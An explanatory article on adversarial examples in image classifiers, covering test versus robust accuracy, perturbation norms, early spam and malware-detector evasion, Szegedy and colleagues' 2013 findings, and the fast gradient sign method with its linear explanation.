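# Adversarial examples in neural networks and what they show about test accuracy

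## Test accuracy, perturbations and how both are measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine learning model gets it wrong, although the right answer, as people judge it, has not changed. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph. A researcher adds a faint pattern, called a perturbation, to a picture of a dog that a neural network labelled correctly. People still see the same dog, but the network now gives some other label. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates early known cases to 1988 and describes work from 2004 on fooling spam filters. Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples for deep image networks in 2013.

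Adversarial examples matter for security, since spammers and malware authors have reasons to fool classifiers, and for anyone who reads test scores. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out that an attacker can often reduce a model's accuracy to that of random guessing, even when the model beats people on the usual tests. Knowing what a classifier computes and what a test score estimates helps explain how both can be true of one model.

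### From pixels to a label

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A grey image has one number per pixel, usually scaled so that 0 is black and 1 is white. A colour image has three per pixel, for red, green and blue, so a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers and one of 224 by 224 has 150,528. A classifier is a function f that takes such a list, x, and returns a label. Neural networks usually compute a score for each class and return the class with the highest score.

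The perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957, used a simple rule to sort images of 20 by 20 pixels into two classes. As the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes it, the perceptron multiplied each pixel by a weight, added up the results, and chose one class if the total was positive and the other if it was not.

A four-pixel version is small enough to work by hand. Take the image x = (0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.4) and the score

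s = x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄ − 0.75

with class A for a positive score and class B otherwise. Here s = 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.75 = 0.15, so the label is A. The images for which s is exactly 0 form the decision boundary, the surface in input space where the answer changes from one class to another. For a perceptron that surface is flat. A deep network stacks many layers of weighted sums with non-linear steps between them, and its boundary can bend.

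Training requires a measure of how wrong an answer is, called the loss. The loss gets smaller as the model gives the correct class a higher probability. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. In the example, the standard formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score of 0.15 into a probability of 0.54 for class A. If A is correct, the loss is −ln 0.54, or 0.62.

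A gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as each adjustable number rises. During training, the adjustable numbers are the weights, and the training algorithm repeatedly moves them a little way against the gradient to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and takes the gradient with respect to the input. For the four-pixel image, it is about (−0.46, +0.46, −0.46, +0.46), so darkening the first and third pixels and lightening the other two will raise the loss and bring the image closer to the boundary. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, define the attacker's task as finding, among all images within a fixed distance of x, the one with the largest loss.

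### What a test set estimates

Researchers judge a classifier on images it did not learn from. They split a collection of labelled images into a training set and a test set, fit the weights on the training set, and count correct answers on the test set. Test accuracy is the share of correct answers. Papers on adversarial examples often call it clean or standard accuracy. For n test images xᵢ with right labels yᵢ,

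test accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Test accuracy is useful as an estimate of how well a model will do on new images, much as a poll of randomly chosen voters estimates the views of the whole electorate. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list three conditions for treating the average error on a test set as the expected error on new cases: the model must be independent of the test data, the test examples must be independent random draws from one fixed source, and there must be enough of them.

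The number of test images needed follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) gives the derivation. If the classifier is fixed before the test set is drawn, each image contributes a 0 or a 1 independently of the others. The probability that accuracy on n test images misses the true average by t or more is then at most 2e^(−2nt²). With 10,000 images, the miss is under 1.4 percentage points at least 95% of the time. With 100 images, the same guarantee allows a miss of 14 points. The bound doesn't depend on the number of pixels or the inner workings of the model, so it applies even to networks that nobody fully understands.

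The guarantee depends on new inputs coming from the same source as the test set. Hardt and Recht say that good test results are evidence about more data from that source and give no good reason to expect success on data from elsewhere. The source can be narrower than it looks. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe an experiment in which researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, by imitating the original procedure. Models did about 11 to 14% worse on the new pictures, though their ranking held.

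An adversarial example violates the assumption of random sampling more thoroughly, because someone searched for it, often with access to the model, and picked it because the model fails on it. A test accuracy of 95% therefore guarantees nothing about such inputs, and failure on them does not contradict any theorem.

Most of the experiments use one of three image collections. MNIST holds 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 grey pixels, and the best methods now label about 99.87% of the test images correctly. CIFAR-10 contains 32-by-32 colour pictures in ten classes, such as frogs, trucks and ships. More than 15,000 papers have used it, according to *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Work as recent as *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) still starts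 from its 10,000 test images. The version that most papers call ImageNet contains web photographs in 1,000 classes, 118 of them dog breeds.

### The size of a perturbation

An attacker who could change an image without limit could replace a dog with a cat, and "cat" would then be the right answer. Most studies therefore cap the size of the perturbation, written δ, at some value ε. They measure size with a norm, a rule that turns a list of changes into one number. *SoK* (2020), a survey of provable defences, describes the two usual norms. The Euclidean norm, or L2, is straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The maximum norm, or L∞, is the size of the largest single change.

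Moving every pixel of the earlier four-pixel image by 0.05 in the direction that raises the loss gives δ = (−0.05, +0.05, −0.05, +0.05). Its Euclidean norm is √(4 × 0.0025) = 0.1 and its maximum norm is 0.05. The new image is (0.85, 0.25, 0.55, 0.45), and its score is −0.05, so the label changes to B. Changing only the first pixel, with δ = (−0.1, 0, 0, 0), gives the same Euclidean norm but a maximum norm of 0.1. The score falls only to 0.05, so the label stays A. Both changes are within a Euclidean limit of 0.1, but only the first is within a maximum-norm limit of 0.05.

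Researchers have settled on a few standard limits for real images. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for classifiers built to resist attack, limits the change to each colour value to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. It also uses a Euclidean limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. The fractions are out of 255 because image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 8/255 is about 3% of the range. The two CIFAR-10 limits allow different changes. Changing all 3,072 numbers in an image by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the Euclidean limit. Yet an attacker can change a single number by half its range and stay within the Euclidean limit.

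These limits roughly approximate the condition that people would still give the input the same label. Carlini and colleagues call the small-norm setting highly limited. A malware author, for instance, does not care how many bytes of a program change as long as it still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues defend the norms anyway, because a precise limit lets experiments refute a claim of robustness, and because a model that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

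### Robust accuracy

With a norm and a limit in place, the second kind of score is easy to write down:

robust accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ]

The minimum is 1 if the model answers correctly for every permitted δ, and 0 otherwise. Robust accuracy is therefore the average, over test images, of the worst result near each image. Because δ = 0 is permitted, robust accuracy cannot exceed test accuracy.

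Accuracy on perturbed images can be far lower than test accuracy. The table covers ten invented test images and two invented models. Each entry is the smallest perturbation, measured in the maximum norm, that makes the model misclassify the image.

| Test image | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.041 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.011 | 0.066 |
| 5 | 0.013 | 0.038 |
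| 6 | 0.016 | 0.090 |
| 7 | 0.019 | 0.025 |
| 8 | 0.022 | 0.045 |
| 9 | 0.027 | 0.071 |
| 10 | already wrong | already wrong |

Both models have a test accuracy of 90%. With a perturbation limit of 0.03, close to 8/255, Model A has a robust accuracy of 0%, because a perturbation within the limit can change each of its nine correct answers to a wrong one. Model B gets only images 3 and 7 wrong under perturbation, so its robust accuracy is 70%. Test accuracy doesn't measure the distance to the decision boundary, so it doesn't show this difference. Robust accuracy also depends on the limit, and at 0.01 Model A's would be 60%.

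Model A is realistic. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report a standard CIFAR-10 network with a test accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0% at 8/255. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that a standard set of attacks reduced the accuracy of nearly all image classifiers without special robustness training to below 10%. Such training helps but only partly solves the problem. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench at the 8/255 limit, and *Auto-ART* (2026) lists one of the stronger entries with a test accuracy of 91.10% and a robust accuracy of 65.87%.

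Adding random noise to the test images would not reliably reveal any of this. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, but an adversary searching for one may find it quickly.

Robust accuracy is hard to measure because nobody can try every permitted δ. Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general. Researchers instead run attacks, most of which follow the gradient of the loss step by step, and count the images on which every attack fails. A successful attack proves that the model fails near that image, but an unsuccessful one doesn't prove that the model is robust there, since a better attack might succeed. The measured figure is therefore an upper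 bound on the true one. If a weak attack had found errors for only six of Model A's nine correct images, its measured robust accuracy would have been 30% instead of 0%.

Some defences distort the gradient so that attacks which follow it stall, even though misclassified inputs remain as close to the original image as before. To make figures comparable, RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks in which each runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed on. For almost all the models, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. Its figures are still upper bounds, so the leaderboard also lists the lowest figure that any other attack has reached. For the top CIFAR-10 model that Croce and colleagues show, adding a further attack lowered robust accuracy from 66.58% to 66.56%. Other methods give lower bounds by proving that no permitted change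 can alter the answer on a given image. These bounds are sound but often fall far below the true value.

### What the attacker knows and wants

Robust accuracy also depends on how much the attacker knows about the model. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. This lets the attacker compute the gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and may only be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. One way around this is to build the adversarial example on a surrogate, a different model that the attacker can inspect, and then try it on the target.

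RobustBench assumes a white-box attacker. Carlini and colleagues justify this assumption with the principle from cryptography that a defence should hold up even when its opponents know how it works. A model that withstands every white-box attack within a given limit also withstands every black-box attack within that limit, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

Attackers also differ in their aims. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack is harder because it must produce a particular wrong answer, such as the label "harmless" for a piece of malware. In their benchmark of attacks built on surrogates, Wang and colleagues run untargeted attacks for 10 steps and targeted ones for 300.

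## The 2013 discovery by Szegedy and colleagues

### Earlier attacks on spam filters and malware detectors

Long before anyone studied adversarial photographs, spammers attacked classifiers by misspelling suspicious words and padding their emails with harmless ones. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the first research on such tricks to 2004.

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled spam filtering as a game. Their filter weighted each word by how much more often it appeared in spam than in ordinary mail, then added up the weights. Each change to a message carried a penalty, and a simulated spammer with access to the weights searched for the changes with the lowest total penalty that would get the message past the filter. In a collection of 2,893 emails, the filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages and blocked two legitimate ones, for an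 accuracy of 96.7%. Once the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the filter missed all 481. A second filter, built to anticipate this exact strategy, missed only 93.

In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption that the spammer can see the filter. Their attacker sent test messages and saw which got through. Excluding runs in which the search never got started, the median attack changed 23 words to get past one filter and 10 to get past another. It needed more than 100,000 test messages when the attacker chose words from a large dictionary, and 10,000 to 25,000 with a list of 1,000 common words.

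These filters were all linear, like the perceptron, and some researchers thought that classifiers with curved boundaries would be safer. Biggio and Roli describe a 2013 experiment in which the best evasion strategy the experimenters could think of got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a non-linear classifier, but that strategy did not use the classifier's gradient. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) used the gradient to attack both neural networks and support vector machines, classifiers that place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

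Their detectors judged a PDF by how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in it. The attacker could only add keywords, because removing content can break the file. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to get a malicious file past a linear support vector machine. An attacker who couldn't see the detector did nearly as well by training a surrogate detector on 100 files. Neural networks seemed harder to fool, but mainly because their gradient was close to zero for most malicious files, so the attacker's search had no direction to follow. The attack was much more successful when its objective included a term that pulled the search towards typical legitimate files.

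Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first posted *Intriguing properties of neural networks* on 21 December 2013. According to Biggio and Roli, the team wanted to know which features of an image a deep network relies on, so they looked for the smallest change that would alter the network's answer. They expected to see changes to the background or the shape of the object, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

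Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, are only partly right to say that the demand for a minimal change separates this work from earlier research, in which an attacker might alter every character of an email. Both spam papers also looked for the smallest change. The surprise in 2013 was how small a change to a photograph could fool even the best networks of the time. Biggio and colleagues had already transferred attacks between classifiers of the same type trained on different data, and Szegedy and colleagues also transferred them between networks of different designs.

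The gradient attack on malware detectors came first, at a conference in September 2013. Biggio and Roli describe the two papers as parallel discoveries. They credit the malware paper with the first adversarial examples on MNIST against non-linear classifiers. However, its digit demonstration, in which a 3 became a "7", attacked a linear classifier and changed the image visibly. Szegedy and colleagues coined the name "adversarial examples", and their paper drew far more attention. ICLR, the machine learning conference that accepted their paper, made it runner-up for the conference's first Test of Time award (ICLR, 2024).

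### Single units and random directions

The paper's title refers to two properties, and adversarial examples are the second. The first concerns what individual units in a network represent. Each layer turns an image into a list of numbers, and each position in the list is called a unit. Researchers often interpreted a unit by collecting the images that gave it the highest values. If those images all showed flowers, researchers called the unit a flower detector.

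Szegedy and colleagues repeated this procedure with random mixtures of units. The usual method ranks images by a single entry of φ(x), the list of numbers for image x. They ranked images by φ(x)·v instead, where v is a random direction, so that every unit contributed. They tried this on MNIST and on AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. The random directions gave groups of images that looked just as coherent as those from single units. In AlexNet, white flowers ranked highest for one unit, and white dogs ranked highest for one random direction. They concluded that meaning belongs to the space of a layer as a whole and that single units have no special role in it.

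Szegedy and colleagues based this on their own interpretation of the images. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, objected that people easily find a theme in any collection of objects, even in lists of random words. A proper control would have measured how much meaning people see in images picked at random.

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used a count instead of human judgement. They counted how many labelled concepts, such as objects, textures and colours, matched at least one of the 256 units in a late layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They then rotated the layer at random, which mixes the units but preserves all distances, and the number of matched concepts fell by 80%. A following layer could undo the rotation exactly, so the network's answers and accuracy would not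 change.

The difference is much smaller in language models. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched units in one model with their closest counterparts in another. The average correlation was 0.27 for the original units and 0.25 after a random rotation. The drop appeared in all 12 pairs of models, but a rotation chosen to maximise the match did better than the original units. The 2013 claim therefore seems too strong, although much of what a layer represents is spread across many units.

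### Searching for the smallest change

For the second property, Szegedy and colleagues set up a targeted, white-box attack. Given an image x with m pixel values and a chosen wrong label t, they wanted to

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = t and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i

The first condition requires the network to give the chosen label. The second keeps each pixel between black and white, so the result is still a valid image.

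This problem is hard to solve directly, because a label either changes or doesn't, and so gives the search no slope to follow. The authors replaced the first condition with the loss for the chosen label, which changes smoothly:

minimise c‖δ‖₂ + loss(x + δ, t) subject to 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1

The number c sets how heavily the search penalizes changes to the image. If c is too high, the search barely changes the image, and the label stays the same. If c is too low, the search changes the image more than necessary.

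The four-pixel classifier from the previous section shows the effect. The image has a score of 0.15, which puts it in class A, and the target is class B. The smallest sufficient change moves each pixel by 0.0375 and has a Euclidean length of 0.075. With c = 1.2, the solution is no change at all. With c = 0.8, it is a change of length 0.28, which takes the score down to −0.41, well past the boundary. As c rises from 0.8 towards 1, the length shrinks towards 0.075, and above 1 the solution no longer reaches class B. The attacker therefore tries different values and keeps the largest c that still gives the target label. (The paper asks for the smallest c, which would fit the formula only if c multiplied the loss.)

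For each value of c, Szegedy and colleagues solved the problem with box-constrained L-BFGS, where "box-constrained" means that every pixel stays within its permitted range. Ordinary gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point. L-BFGS also uses the changes in slope over its last few steps to estimate how the surface curves, which gives better directions and step lengths. A full description of the curvature for a 224-by-224 colour image would need more than 22 billion numbers, and L-BFGS avoids storing them by keeping only data from those recent steps.

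If the loss were shaped like a single bowl, this procedure would find the smallest change that causes the error. A neural network's loss has many dips, and the search may settle in one that isn't the deepest. The changes it finds can therefore be larger than necessary, but never smaller. If even these changes are invisible, the network is at least as vulnerable as they suggest.

### Ostriches and digits

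The best-known pictures in the paper were made to fool AlexNet. Szegedy and colleagues took photographs that the network had labelled correctly, including one of a school bus, and searched for changes that would make it label them "ostrich". It gave that label to every altered picture they printed. They had to magnify the changes tenfold to make them visible, and they said they had picked the examples at random.

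Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion as the root mean square change in pixel values, √(Σδᵢ²/m), with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The average over 64 images was 0.0065, or about 1.7/255. For a 224-by-224 colour image, this corresponds to a Euclidean length of about 2.5.

Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness as AlexNet's in a network with about a billion adjustable numbers, which other researchers had trained on some 10 million unlabelled images from YouTube. With a classifier on top to separate cars from everything else, the network recognised a set of car pictures but failed to recognise slightly altered copies. Szegedy and colleagues report that for every network and image they tested, they found an adversarial example hard to tell from the original.

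On MNIST, the direction of a change mattered much more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise, which shifted each pixel by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 1, equal to the whole range from black to white. People could hardly read the digits, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Perturbations chosen by the search, with a distortion of about 0.06, left the digits easy to read but reduced accuracy to 0%.

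The 0% figure is a result of the procedure, since the search continued on each image until it succeeded. The informative number is the distortion needed to reach it, which averaged between 0.058 and 0.14 for the six MNIST classifiers in the main experiment. In this small group, the hardest classifier to fool (0.14) was a linear model with a test error of 20%, and the easiest (0.058) was a network with two hidden layers of 100 units and a test error of only 1.64%.

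### Do the examples fool other networks?

To check whether adversarial examples depended on accidents of one network's training, Szegedy and colleagues made examples for each of six classifiers and tested them on the other five. Three of the classifiers were linear and differed only in weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small. Two were networks with two hidden layers, one with 100 units per layer and the other with 200. The last was a linear classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network that learns features by reproducing its own input.

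The table gives the percentage of images each classifier got wrong. The experiment used altered training images, so the first row gives each classifier's error on the unaltered training set.

| Images altered for | Distortion | Linear, weak decay | Linear, medium decay | Linear, strong decay | 100-unit network | 200-unit network | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alteration | 0 | 6.7 | 10 | 21.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |
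| Linear, weak decay | 0.062 | 100 | 11.7 | 22.7 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Linear, medium decay | 0.1 | 87.1 | 100 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 |
| Linear, strong decay | 0.14 | 71.9 | 76.2 | 100 | 48.1 | 47 | 34.4 |
| 100-unit network | 0.058 | 28.9 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 |
| 200-unit network | 0.065 | 38.2 | 14 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 |
| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4 | 16 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 |
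| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 5 | 10.1 | 18.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.3 | 15.6 | 11.3 | 22.7 | 5 | 4.3 | 3.1 |

Some of these figures don't show transfer. The linear model with strong decay got 21.1% of the images made for the 100-unit network wrong, but it already got 21.2% of the unaltered images wrong, so the attack had no effect on it. Most of the other figures in its column are only a few points above that level. The 100-unit network's 20.3% error on images made for the 200-unit network is much stronger evidence of transfer, because that network made no errors on the originals.

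The images with the highest transfer rates were also the most distorted. Images made for the linear model with strong decay fooled the two deeper networks almost half the time, but their distortion was 0.14, more than twice that of the images made for the networks themselves. The table can't show whether linear models are better sources of transferable examples or whether larger perturbations transfer better. But the size of the distortion alone doesn't explain the errors, because noise with more than twice the distortion caused error rates of only 5% and 4.3% in the same two networks.

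In a second experiment, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. This time they altered test images, of which each network got about 2% wrong before any alteration. Adversarial examples made for a network trained on the first half, with an average distortion of 0.062, raised the error of a network of the same design trained on the second half to only 5.9%. With Gaussian noise of about the same size, the error was 2.4%.

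The effect was much larger when Szegedy and colleagues extended each perturbation in the same direction, to a distortion of 0.1. The second network's error rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of the same size. It makes sense that the larger perturbations had more effect, because a minimal change takes an image just past the boundary of the network it was made for, and another network's boundary may lie a little further on.

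The 43% figure is towards the upper end of the range. Across all four pairings of networks trained on different halves, error rates ranged from 5.1% to 8.2% for minimal changes and from 22% to 50% for amplified ones. Networks trained on the same half shared more of their errors. When Szegedy and colleagues gave the first network's examples to a network of a different design trained on the same images, it misclassified 26.2% of those with minimal changes and 98% of those with amplified ones.

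Transfer between the halves can't come from memorising particular training images, since the networks had none in common. But the test was narrow, because all the networks were small, used the same kind of unit, and learned from images from a single source. Later attacks on models that an attacker can't inspect use much stronger versions of transfer.

Szegedy and colleagues also tried adding adversarial examples to the training data. They kept a pool of examples, regularly replaced some of them, and mixed the pool with the ordinary digits. A small network trained this way had a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, a method that switches off random units during training. The method only helped when they perturbed the outputs of each layer as well as the images. They measured the gain in ordinary test error, and Shalizi pointed out that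 the training might just have moved the adversarial examples elsewhere.

### How much a network can magnify a change

To see where the instability could come from, Szegedy and colleagues calculated how much each layer of AlexNet can magnify a change to its input. They used the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L for which

‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖

holds for every input x and every change δ. If L is 3, the output never moves more than three times as far as the input.

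For a layer that computes weighted sums, the constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. The steps between the weighted sums in AlexNet, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, don't increase distances. A bound for the whole network is therefore the product of the bounds for its layers. The authors report these values:

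| Layer | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 2.75 |
| Convolutional 2 | 10 |
| Convolutional 3 | 7 |
| Convolutional 4 | 7.5 |
| Convolutional 5 | 11 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 |

The product of the layers' upper bounds is about 790,000. Even the first layer can nearly triple the length of a change, so the instability could begin there and grow with every layer.

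The product is only an upper limit, though, and the real magnification may be far lower. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 10, so the product is 100. But the two layers together return every input unchanged, so their combined constant is 1. A network reaches the product only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. The figure of 790,000 is therefore consistent with adversarial examples but doesn't show that they exist.

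A small bound would have been much more informative. Suppose an image's highest class score is 10 points above its second highest. A change δ can shrink the gap between two scores by at most √2 L‖δ‖, so no change shorter than 10/(√2 L) can alter the label. If L were 2, this guaranteed distance would be about 3.5, which is longer than the average ostrich perturbation. With L at 790,000, it is about 0.000009, far too small to be useful. Szegedy and colleagues suggested adding a training penalty to keep the bounds low.

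Shalizi did not find the analysis a persuasive explanation. A Lipschitz constant describes the worst case over all possible inputs, including ones that look nothing like photographs, while adversarial examples lie close to particular real images. The bounds also do not explain transfer, because two networks could both be unstable and still fail on completely different inputs.

### Rare but dense pockets

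Szegedy and colleagues ended their paper by asking how networks that did well on images they had never seen could be confused by images that look just like ordinary ones. Doing well on new images normally suggests that a network has learned something general about its classes, yet these confusing images turned up near virtually every test case.

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" of the input space that are extremely improbable but dense, and they compared them to the rational numbers. Every interval on the number line, however short, contains a rational number, but a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being rational. Similarly, a random test set would almost never include an adversarial example, even if there were one next to every image in it. Shalizi records a similar point from his reading group's discussion, that a classifier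 could be wrong on a dense set of inputs without any effect on its average error.

The comparison with fractions on the number line can't be exact, because the scores of these networks change continuously with the input. If a wrong class is clearly ahead at one point, it is also ahead at all points close enough to it, so each pocket has some volume, unlike a single fraction. The hypothesis could still hold in a looser sense if the pockets are so small that random sampling hardly ever finds them. The noise experiments support this looser version, since random changes as large as the adversarial ones caused few additional errors.

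The results with amplified perturbations fit less well with the idea that each adversarial example lies in a small, isolated pocket. If it did, a longer step in the same direction should often pass all the way through the pocket. In the experiment with the two halves, the longer step still fooled the original network every time, and it fooled the other networks much more often than the minimal step did. This suggests that the regions of error extend well beyond the boundary and partly overlap between networks.

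Shalizi's notes also include an alternative explanation from David Choi, an audience member. In a space with many dimensions, most of a region's volume lies close to its surface, so most images might be near a decision boundary whatever the classifier. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that they had no deep understanding of how often adversarial examples occur and left the question to future research. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that the main cause was the networks' linear behaviour.

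## The fast gradient sign method and the linear explanation

The linear explanation reversed Szegedy and colleagues' earlier suspicion that deep networks were vulnerable because they are highly nonlinear. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that linear classifiers also fail on adversarial examples.

### Small changes that add up

A linear classifier's weighted sum of the pixels is the dot product w·x of the weights w and the pixels x. A perturbation δ changes it to

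w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ

so the whole effect of the attack is w·δ. Suppose the attacker can change each pixel by at most ε. The best choice is to raise every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and lower every pixel that has a negative weight by ε, which gives δ = ε sign(w). Each pixel then adds ε|wᵢ| to the score, and nothing cancels. With n pixels and an average weight size of m, the total is

w·δ = ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

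The effect on the score grows in proportion to the number of pixels, n, while the largest change to any pixel stays at ε.

An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If every weight has a size of 0.05 and ε is 0.1, the attacker can move the score by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92. That is enough to raise the score from −1.96 to 1.96 and the probability of class A from 12% to 88%.

Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down. Each pixel adds either 0.005 or −0.005 to the score, and most of these contributions cancel. The typical size of the total, measured by its standard deviation, is 0.005 × √784 = 0.14. The chosen perturbation therefore has 28 times the effect of a random one with the same pixel changes. In general, the ratio is

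εmn / (εm√n) = √n

For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 numbers, the ratio is about 388, or somewhat lower if the weights differ in size. This is a simple reason why random noise did so little damage in the 2013 experiments.

Goodfellow and colleagues also point out that ordinary image files discard differences smaller than 1/255 of the range from black to white. A classifier should not respond to changes that small, but a linear classifier with enough inputs may. They call this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside a picture.

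### One step along the gradient

A deep network may be nearly linear close to any given image, even though it is not linear overall. Goodfellow and colleagues expected this because designers often choose units that behave linearly over wide ranges, which makes networks easier to train. An example is the rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

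If J(x) is the loss for image x, the usual linear approximation is

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + δ·∇J(x)

where ∇J(x) is the gradient with respect to the pixels. Only the last term depends on δ, and it has the same form as w·δ, with the gradient in place of the weights. The best perturbation within the limit is therefore

δ = ε sign(∇J(x))

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It needs only one gradient calculation, while the L-BFGS search of 2013 needed many. For the four-pixel image from the first section and ε = 0.05, the method gives (−0.05, +0.05, −0.05, +0.05), the change that moved the image into class B. No other perturbation within the limit raises the loss more for a two-class linear model like that one. In a deep network, how well the method works depends on how close to linear the loss is over a distance of ε.

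Goodfellow and colleagues tried FGSM on several kinds of model. A softmax classifier computes one linear score per class and turns the scores into probabilities. A maxout network is a deep network in which each unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. A radial basis function (RBF) network is much less linear, because its units respond strongly only to inputs near particular points.

| Test set | Model | ε | Error under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
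|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Softmax classifier | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| MNIST | Maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| MNIST | RBF network | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

An ε of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, so these perturbations are easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank, and that people can still read the digits easily. The CIFAR-10 limit is hard to compare with the later standard of 8/255 because they rescaled the pixels to a standard deviation of about 0.5. On ImageNet, a perturbation of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, changed the label the GoogLeNet network gave to a photograph.

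Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took the success of this simple one-step attack as evidence that adversarial examples arise because networks behave almost linearly. If the loss curved sharply around each image, a single step in a straight line would often fail to fool the network.

### Broad regions and shared mistakes

If the loss rises steadily in some direction, as the linear explanation holds, any perturbation that moves the input far enough in that direction should work. Adversarial examples should then fill broad regions rather than the "pockets" that Szegedy and colleagues described. To check this, Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a 4 further and further along its FGSM direction and recorded the maxout network's score for each digit. The scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. The test covered only one image, but the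 result fits the 2013 finding that longer steps in the same direction fooled more networks.

Broad regions make two models likely to fail on the same image, but they don't explain why the models often give the same wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. That classifier's weights change little when it is trained on a different sample of the data, so its mistakes would change little too.

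They tested this by making adversarial examples for a maxout network and giving them to a softmax classifier and an RBF network. Of the examples that fooled the maxout network, the softmax classifier gave the same wrong digit for 54.6% and the RBF network for 16.0%. Much of this difference arose because the RBF network made fewer mistakes. On examples that the softmax classifier and the maxout network both got wrong, they gave the same digit 84.6% of the time. The corresponding figure for the RBF network was 54.3%.

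The first figure supports the hypothesis, but the second is harder to interpret. Two models choosing at random among nine wrong digits would agree only 11% of the time, so 54.3% is high for a supposedly non-linear network. Goodfellow and colleagues infer that the RBF network must be partly linear as well. The agreement may also arise because some digits look alike, so almost any classifier tends to mistake a distorted 4 for a 9. The softmax classifier failed to reproduce 45.4% of the maxout network's errors, and Goodfellow and colleagues accept that linearity explains only part of the errors that models share.

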